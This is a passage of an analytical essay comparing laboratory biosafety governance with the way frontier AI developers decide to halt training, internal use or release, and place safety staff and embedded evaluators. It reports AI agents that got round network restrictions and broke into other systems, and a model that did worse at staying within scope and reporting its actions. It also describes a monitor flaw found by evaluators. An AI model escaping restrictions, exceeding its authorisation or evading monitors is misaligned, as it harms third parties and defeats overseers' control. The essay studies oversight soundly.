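The main objection to independence is that it cuts safety staff off from the work. A safety officer at one of FDA's centres told GAO that having the centres' safety staff report to the central office could create an "us versus them" mentality between safety staff and researchers. Researchers might then stop coming to them for help. Eastern's health physicists depended on this kind of goodwill.

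At FDA and the CDC, neither closeness to researchers nor independence from the centres was enough on its own. The safety staff in FDA's centres were close to the researchers, but their managers could tell them to withhold PIs' names. The CDC's old safety office was outside the centres' control, but some scientists ignored it because they thought it did not understand laboratories.

An organisation can have both, because whom safety staff report to and where they spend the day are separate choices. Eastern's health physicists, for example, belonged to the central safety staff but were regularly in the laboratories.

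This suggests that FDA could have let its central office decide the pay, promotion and dismissal of the centres' safety staff while keeping those staff at the centres. A PI might trust them a little less at first. But the officer who decides whether to report a PI's name would no longer have a boss who wants it left out, and researchers nearby would still know whom to ask about a leaking glove box.

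It would help less with disputes about the science itself. If nobody in the central office understands virology, a biosafety officer who thinks an altered virus is dangerous will get a prompt and sympathetic hearing, but the office won't be able to tell whether the officer is right. The CDC's first panel seems to have understood this when it asked for a biomedical scientist in the Director's office. A university with one safety director for every kind of hazard would need to give that director the money to call in an expert, preferably one who doesn't work for the PI.

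## Who can stop a training run or a release at an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. Its capability teams, which work to make the models more capable, resemble a university's PIs because the organisation's income and reputation depend on them. Its safety staff test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and design safeguards. The chief executive often has the final say on the company's riskiest projects, whereas a university president rarely decides whether an experiment goes ahead. Reporting to the chief executive therefore helps AI safety staff less than reporting to the president helps a biosafety officer, because the chief executive may be the person the safety staff need to stop.

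### Training, internal use and release

Someone could stop work on a new model at three points. The developer first decides whether to start training. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge quantity of text and other data over weeks or months. The developer then decides whether staff may use the model inside the company, for example to write software or do AI research, and finally whether to release it to customers.

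A release is the easiest stage to stop, because staff can test the finished model and a delay mostly means lost sales. But a model can do harm before its release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from May to July 2026, when OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. The agents got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A veto over releases would not have helped, and one over internal tests would have helped only if somebody had understood the traffic sooner.

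Stopping a training run before it starts is like a biosafety committee vetoing an experiment, except that safety staff have less evidence. The committee can see which gene a PI wants to insert, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so safety staff have to base their case on the previous model and on forecasts. Halting a run that has already begun is safer than halting a chemical reaction. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a pause delays the work but loses little of it.

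### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on risks of severe harm, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject these, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The April 2025 version defines leadership as the chief executive or a designee, and allows the board to reverse a decision. OpenAI's safety staff therefore advise on these decisions, much as NIH expected biosafety officers to do in 1979.

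The board's committee has more power than the advisory group because it can delay a release until the company resolves its safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025). Peters reported for The Verge that when OpenAI gave the committee this role in 2024, the chair was Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, and the company's leaders were to brief the members on the safety evaluations of major releases. The committee therefore learns about a model largely from the people who may want to release it, as a biosafety officer learns about a laboratory from its PI. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release.

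OpenAI's rules are looser for training and internal use than for release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and only a model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). This framework applies to internal use only in some cases that involve models evading oversight. It allows approval for "continued development and internal use" when the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not identify who gives that approval. It also lists the head of preparedness among those who may propose changes to it, although OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI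 Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and makes sure safety work has enough resources. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a report on the risks of its models. The chief executive and the officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether its assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it.

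Both must approve, so the officer appears to have a veto. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them and does not specify who can dismiss the officer. A rule like the Basel Committee's on dismissing chief risk officers would fill part of that gap. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. Someone in that position knows the work and, unlike most biosafety officers, has the standing to argue with a chief executive, but is hardly independent of the research.

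Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They have to approve it in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the danger Anthropic's model adds to that from other companies' models. For example, if two rivals already sold models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, Anthropic could argue that a third would make little difference. It makes sense to require extra approval for that argument, since every company could make it about the others.

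Once Anthropic determines that a model already in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff could therefore have been using the model for weeks before outsiders can read the analysis and object.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them.

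Two revisions in April partly made up for this. According to Anthropic (2026), the first clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should, and the second let the Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust can now learn more than before, but it still cannot halt a model except in the marginal-risk cases. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that the risk reports let Anthropic signal that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed.

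Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that comes close to a dangerous capability needs a response plan, which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve. That version does not name an individual who makes the final decision.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, who draft the risk report, and reviewers |
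| Who decides | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the board can do | Reverse a decision; its safety committee can delay a release | Approve or refuse, with the Trust, when marginal risk plays a major role |
| Rule for internal use | Approval when the remaining risk is acceptable, with no named approver | Same deciders; published analysis up to 30 days after finding a much riskier model in use |

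### The stops of 2026

Both companies stopped something in 2026. On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and the other about reporting what it had done (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

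The coverage does not establish who made this decision, though it looks like safety staff did, since safety tests supplied the evidence and the head of safety explained it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designate would have decided, perhaps on the advisory group's recommendation. Safety staff at OpenAI have real power if Jain prevented a release that the chief executive wanted. If everyone looked at the scores and agreed, OpenAI's leaders listen to evidence, which is good news, but we still don't know what happens when they don't want to act on it.

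eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had also paused advanced training while it established alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It reported that safety monitoring would add 20 per cent to the computing needed during development. The pause is consistent with OpenAI's rule that models at the Critical threshold need safeguards even before release.

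Anthropic's main stop came earlier in a model's development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" to require better alignment and security before training the next generation, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

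The "we" is vague, though under Anthropic's policy it should have included the Responsible Scaling Officer. Safety staff may well have asked for the delay, but the chief executive announced it as the company's own choice, and nothing public suggests that he had wanted to start training and someone stopped him. The delay is therefore good evidence that the company's leaders are cautious, but very weak evidence that anyone below them can impose a delay. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide.

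In his essay, Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. This may be more useful to safety staff than the longer delay, because the work is on hold by default and they don't have to call a stop. That removes the social pressure that keeps technicians and students quiet. But two weeks is not long to find a subtle fault, and someone still has to decide what to do if staff find one just before the wait ends.

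Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, criticized such measures after Anthropic changed its pace earlier in the year, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A chief executive who can choose to pause work can also restart it, and safety staff who relied on the pause have no right to keep it in place.

### A named person, a date, a number and a tested stop

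Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for any company that claims someone there can say no. The company must name the person who owns the decision, not just a committee or job title. It must give the date the arrangement took effect. It must publish a number that others can measure, such as how many decisions staff challenged and how many changed as a result. It must also show that someone has used the power to stop or tested it under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

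They do not score any companies, but the policies and events described above are enough for a rough attempt at two of them:

| Part of the test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | No. The framework refers to "OpenAI Leadership" | Partly. The policy identifies two posts but not the people in them |
| A date | Yes. April 2025 and May 2026 | Yes. July 2026 |
| A number | None in the two frameworks | No count of challenged or changed decisions in the policy |
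| A stop, used or tested | Used: a shelved release and a training pause | Used: a six-week training delay |

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework would fail the first part, since it relies on councils.

The most serious failure is that neither company publishes a count of the decisions that changed after a challenge. If OpenAI's advisory group made 40 recommendations in a year and leadership rejected one, the group might have had a good deal of influence, or it might have recommended only what leadership already wanted. A count of changed decisions would help to tell these apart, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues consider it more informative than a count of stops. Either company could publish it without revealing anything about its models.

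The fourth part of the test is too easy to pass. Both companies get credit for stops that their chief executives may have chosen themselves, which are not evidence that anyone else could have insisted. A better requirement would be a stop that went against the wishes of whoever was running the project. Such stops may be rare, and companies will not want to publicise them, but a drill could partly replace them. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order an unannounced halt to a small training run, while an outside evaluator recorded whether the run stopped, how long it took and who tried to get the order reversed.

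Rosenbacke and colleagues also want an independent supervisor inside each company with the power to halt a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run. They compare the general idea to a rocket launch, in which controllers poll every station and one "no-go" holds the rocket. That may be how a countdown works, but NASA's Griffin approved Discovery's launch despite two recorded objections. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping the records they recommend. That interest doesn't make their test a bad one, and anybody can apply it without buying anything.

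### Twelve frameworks and the missing auditors

OpenAI and Anthropic differ from most of the industry, at least in their written policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

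The scores for who oversees whom were particularly uneven. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on having an executive responsible for risk, because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Three companies scored 25 per cent for mentioning something similar, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for big steps like pausing development, and left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. A company that copied the best governance practice from each of its peers would have scored 75 per cent on governance, against a median of 20 per cent.

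These scores rate documents, so a company with a thin policy might still have a powerful head of safety. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice and that scoring involves judgement. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since their benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience. But gaps in the document matter because a safety officer in a dispute with a chief executive has little else to appeal to.

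Internal audit is the third of what companies often call the three lines of defence. The first line is the people who do the work and own its risks, who are the PIs in a university and the capability teams in an AI company. The second line, such as an EHS office or an AI safety team, sets rules for the first and challenges it. Internal auditors check whether the other two lines are doing what the company claims, and report to the board rather than to the managers they check.

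An internal auditor could tell the board about safety staff's objections, but would not decide whether a model is safe to release. For example, the auditor could compare what safety staff recommended for last year's ten biggest releases with what the company did, and report any objections the board had not heard about. This would address the weakness of OpenAI's committee, which depends on leaders for its briefings. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that auditors could find safety practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and be a contact for whistleblowers.

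The main difficulty is finding auditors with enough expertise. Checking whether a meeting took place needs no special knowledge, but an auditor who judges the quality of the tests has to understand them, and most people who do already work in the first two lines. The lines can also overlap, because safety staff at AI companies often build safeguards as well as judging them. Even so, the simpler kind of audit might have alerted the CDC's leaders sooner to the failed check on its COVID-19 test.

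Nobody seems to have repeated the scoring since both companies revised their documents. Anthropic's current policy includes a regular internal review and, roughly once a year, a review in which an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. The outside review covers part of what an auditor would check, but not whether the decisions were good. OpenAI's new framework mentions a chief compliance officer and a yearly assessment of the framework itself, but describes no internal audit of decisions about models. Both companies may have improved a little on this point, but Anthropic has weakened its promise to stop.

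### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance they use to make sure they follow it. The law does not require a risk officer, an auditor or anyone with a veto. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but they consider it unclear what would count as a violation. A vague framework also contains fewer specific commitments that a company could be fined for breaking.

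SB 53 gives stronger protection to people who report dangers. A developer may not punish certain employees for telling the authorities, or a manager who can act, that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, if the employees have reasonable cause to believe this. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

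The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety evaluator who reports a dangerous model would normally qualify, but an engineer on a capability team who noticed the same fault might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers breaches of the law. Laboratories, by contrast, commonly let anyone raise the alarm but give only safety staff real authority. The restriction could matter in a case like OpenAI's escaped agents, where engineers saw the traffic first.

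The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act, is more specific about internal responsibility and follows the three lines fairly closely. Signatories assign oversight to the board or another independent body, ownership of the risks to executives, and support and monitoring to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance to the board. A signatory whose safety officer was also its chief science officer would need to give the monitoring role to someone else.

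The code is weaker than SB 53 on whistleblowing. It treats annual reminders of the company's whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against people who give regulators well-founded information, as examples of a healthy risk culture. OpenAI's framework assigns oversight under the code to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which seems unlikely to be able to stop a training run in California.

Neither text gives safety staff the right to halt anything. They protect a person who reports a danger, but the work can continue until someone with authority acts on the report. Anthropic's policy goes further than the laws in some respects. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer also goes to a board member. At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports and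 could notice if the published version leaves out something important, but they too can only report it.

### Whether safety staff should have a veto

Giving safety staff a veto would produce false alarms. Suppose a company makes 100 decisions about training, internal use and release, of which 5 would be seriously dangerous. A good safety officer stops 4 of the 5 dangerous ones but also 10 of the 95 safe ones, so 10 of the 14 stops are false alarms. If every stop lasts six weeks, false alarms cause 60 weeks of delay, or 15 weeks for each danger avoided. Managers would start to see the officer as a nuisance, and the officer might respond by stopping fewer decisions.

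The numbers are invented, but the problem is real whenever danger is rare. Its size depends mostly on how long each stop lasts. If someone independent ruled on each stop within a week and reliably lifted the mistaken ones, the time lost to false alarms would fall to 10 weeks, or two and a half weeks for each danger avoided. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar system, with a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend and a fast right of appeal. Sweden's workplace inspectors already give such quick rulings. AI has no such inspectors, and deciding whether a model is deceptive may take much longer than checking a fume hood.

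A harder objection is that rivals will continue. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead. A company with a veto could fall behind rivals without one, and if those rivals are more reckless, the world may be no safer. This was Anthropic's reason for dropping its unconditional promise. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of only two to three days.

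That estimate is a good reason not to expect one company's veto to slow the whole industry, but there are other reasons to have one. A company that trains a model it cannot yet protect from theft creates a danger whatever its rivals do. The argument about rivals is also much weaker for internal tests, where the danger may be that the company's own agents break into someone else's computers, and strongest for long pauses in training. For those pauses, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that binding stops take effect only once an agreed number of companies have signed up. This is sensible, but until then safety staff would have no binding stop to use.

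The most serious objection is that the thresholds are unclear. A laboratory can define imminent danger reasonably well, but the danger from an AI model is often a matter of judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that this required more subjective assessments than it would like. One version of that threshold requires the rate of progress to double, and it must be plausible that AI caused much of the increase. If the industry normally achieves a ninefold improvement in a year, a doubled rate would be 81-fold (9 × 9), because the company would make two years' progress in one. Anthropic revised the definition twice between April and July, and admitted that it had been difficult to apply.

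An officer with a veto and a threshold like that could stop almost anything or almost nothing. The chief executive could reasonably ask why one employee's judgement should outweigh everyone else's, and the officer would have no measurement to point to. This is the same kind of dispute as the one between the PI and the postdoctoral researcher over an altered virus, but with much more money at stake.

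A company can avoid this problem by tying the veto to unfinished checks rather than to a level of danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that, before starting, a company publish what it must complete before moving to the next step, such as particular evaluations or the investigation of any serious incident. The safety officer could then hold up a release because two of eight tests were incomplete, which is much easier to establish than that the model is dangerous. They admit that this only moves the judgement to the choice of tests. But staff would make that choice months earlier, when no finished model was waiting for release and less money depended on the answer.

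For the cases that remain, a temporary veto seems better than a permanent one. The safety officer could halt a training run, an internal use or a release for, say, two weeks. The chief executive could resume sooner only with approval from the board's safety committee, which would hear from the officer directly and publish how many requests it had granted. A mistaken halt would delay the company by at most two weeks, unless the committee agreed with the officer. A chief executive with a compliant board could still override the officer every time, but would have to do so on the record, as Griffin did.

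## Where AI developers place their safety staff

A safety officer who can halt a training run for two weeks must first learn that something is wrong with it, which depends largely on where the officer works. Many AI safety researchers belong to a separate safety team. Others work in the capability teams that build the models. Since 2026, a few embedded evaluators have also worked inside the companies, with access close to an employee's, but they are employed by another organisation.

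| Placement | What the staff can see | Who sets their priorities | What they can do when they object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety team | Models they test, and whatever the capability teams share | The head of safety, within a budget set by the company's leaders | Take the objection up their own reporting line |
| Safety researchers inside a capability team | The daily work of building a model | The manager who has to finish the model | Argue with that manager or go over the manager's head |
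| Embedded evaluators | What their agreement with the company covers | Their own organisation, within an agreed scope | Tell the company's leaders and publish |

Many jobs fall somewhere between these typical cases. People in all three positions can also resign, and much of the public learned about the best-known separate team through resignations.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who already ran the company's alignment research. OpenAI gave them four years and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Compute is computing power, which for an AI company mostly means specialised chips.

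Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or something else. The words "to date" also meant that OpenAI could have kept its promise while the team's share of computing power became tiny. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023, gave the team 20 of them permanently and then doubled its total every year. The team's share would fall to 10 per cent after one year and to 1.25 per cent after four (20 / 1,600).

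About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI didn't keep the promise under any interpretation, and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI does not seem to have published figures that would settle the matter, so the evidence comes almost entirely from the team's side, though Leike was in a good position to know.

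Sutskever left at the same time. Within days, OpenAI had closed the team, ten months into its planned four years, and moved the remaining members to other research groups.

The case is an imperfect test of separate safety teams. In November 2023 Sutskever joined the board members who dismissed Altman. Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. The team might have done better if its most powerful supporter had not fallen out with the person who controlled its resources. Still, it is surprising that a team led by the chief scientist ran short of chips, because people usually attribute the weakness of safety staff in universities to their low status.

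### Four closures in 27 months

OpenAI later closed other teams. In October 2024 it disbanded AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, and the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 it closed Mission Alignment, a small team set up in September 2024 to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. It closed the Preparedness team in August 2026.

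These teams did different jobs, and Mission Alignment was not mainly a technical safety team, so the closures do not show that OpenAI does less safety research. It still had a head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

AI developers have a good reason to spread safety researchers among their capability teams. A researcher who helps prepare the training data may notice that it rewards a model for cheating, and can fix it that afternoon. A separate team might discover the cheating months later, in a finished model that the company wants to sell. But the researcher's manager has a deadline, and may decide that the fix can wait.

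Spreading safety staff across teams also makes the safety effort harder to measure. Journalists could ask how many chips OpenAI's Superalignment team received because the team had a name, leaders and a promised budget. If the same researchers work in ten groups, outsiders can't easily tell whether they still spend their time on safety.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has kept groups with their own safety mandates. Leike joined in May 2024 to lead alignment research. Evan Hubinger leads an alignment stress-testing group, which, according to Hubinger's January 2024 announcement, looks for ways that Anthropic's own alignment techniques and evaluations could fail. The group's role is close to that of the second line of defence in a bank, although its members are researchers.

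Hubinger also criticises the company in public. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Hubinger kept the job. Few biosafety officers could speak like this about their own university, so at least some of Anthropic's safety staff are unusually free to object, but that does not mean they can change what the company trains.

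Google DeepMind has placed separate safety teams within one larger organisation. In August 2024 three of its safety leaders, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, described an AGI Safety and Alignment team with two parts. One did alignment research and the other, Frontier Safety, tested models for dangerous capabilities. Another team, Gemini Safety, handled safety training for the company's current models. Dragan led the whole organisation.

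This resembles the anchored arrangement that DiBenigno found useful in the US Army. Researchers who work on Gemini's next release can discuss their work with colleagues who have no release to finish. The account is more than two years old, and Google DeepMind may have reorganised since.

### How outsiders got inside

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through a remote connection shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

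*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first embedded assessment took place in March 2026. One employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing one setting made the software misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

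A second assessment was less satisfactory. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. But they could ask OpenAI's staff how the company had put its data together, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first set was limited.

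In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced its arrangement in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff could use much the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The company also gave them equipment and a place to work, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

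OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations with separate tasks:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at the company for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- **METR** is to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards.
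- **Transluce**, a research organisation, has six weeks on site to review how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training runs.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
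|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessment team | Agreed separately for each assessment |
| Company veto over reports | None | None, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Power to stop training or release | None | None |

### Whom the evaluators may talk to

The harshest complaints about OpenAI's programme concern limits on evaluators' access to employees and their messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with anyone else who approaches its evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the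 organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that someone had switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

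That is a sensible protection against rumours. The list of approved contacts is harder to defend, because an evaluator doesn't know in advance who has noticed something. Eastern University's health physicists found out which laboratories to watch through chance conversations with whoever was at the bench. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but argues that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise.

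### What METR could publish

METR's work at Anthropic gives the first real indication of what embedded evaluators can do. Its staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, starting before the public announcement. They held about fifteen interviews and put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that is roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

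METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speedup. Anthropic has at times defined its threshold for automated research as a doubling of the pace with AI as a major cause, so METR's estimate is close to that threshold.

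In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed its early warning threshold. METR, an outside organisation, had used Anthropic's private data to disagree publicly with the company about whether its models had crossed its own threshold. University biosafety officers rarely get to do anything similar.

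Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

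The terms for METR's earlier work looked worse but led to fewer redactions. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and to redact anything in it, but it redacted nothing. That review relied only on the company's internal risk report, so it probably contained fewer secrets. Evaluators with better access learn more but can publish less of it, which makes the right to disclose redactions more valuable than it sounds.

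Besides publishing, evaluators can apparently get a developer's documents corrected. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed, because of other evidence, that the risk was very low, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. No comparable evidence shows that evaluators have changed a decision to train or release a model.

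If Anthropic or OpenAI ignores a warning, the evaluators cannot halt anything. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each company make a senior employee accountable for responding to findings, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board. As evaluation matures, they also want evaluators to take the worst unresolved cases to a government body. Evaluators using these routes would still depend on someone else to act, but the routes would have helped the safety staff at Texas Tech, whose findings never reached the officials with power over professors.

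OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a flaw in a monitoring system, since an early report could show people how to exploit it. It is less reasonable for a finding that the company has misdescribed a risk, because the public may be relying on that description until the finding is published.

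### How far the laboratory comparison holds

Researchers have compared AI companies with laboratories before. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues looked for lessons on how companies should govern AI that they use internally. They focused mainly on the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides because harm from these can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. They proposed a technical team to monitor internal use and a board to oversee decisions about it, similar to an EHS office and a biosafety committee. The comparison is useful, but AI companies differ from laboratories in at least four ways.

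Many AI safety staff publish influential research and could do the work of the people they oversee. This can give them a standing that safety coordinators in university labs lack. A PI may question a coordinator's standing, but Sutskever's was well established at OpenAI. AI safety staff can also leave for a rival, as Leike did within weeks of resigning from OpenAI, whereas a graduate student who leaves may lose a degree. These advantages give AI safety staff more bargaining power but don't fully protect them. In May 2024, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

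A broken fume hood mainly threatens the people who work beside it, so they have a selfish reason to complain. The worst harm from an AI model would fall mostly on outsiders. If a disaster affected all 8 billion people equally, the employees of a 5,000-person company would together bear less than a millionth of the harm. In the earlier centrifuge example, the researcher who called a stop personally avoided a fifth of the expected loss. AI staff would have to act almost entirely out of concern for other people, which many do seem to have. But evidence about workers protecting themselves is a poor guide to whether people will take risks for strangers.

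**Computing power.** Capability teams need chips much as PIs need laboratory space, and companies never have enough. An EHS officer can inspect a laboratory without taking up any of its benches, but safety researchers need chips to test models and try out safeguards. Whoever allocates the chips can therefore weaken oversight without overruling anyone, as Leike's account suggests. Chip allocation is easier to measure than goodwill, so a company could publish the share that goes to safety each quarter, and an embedded evaluator could check it.

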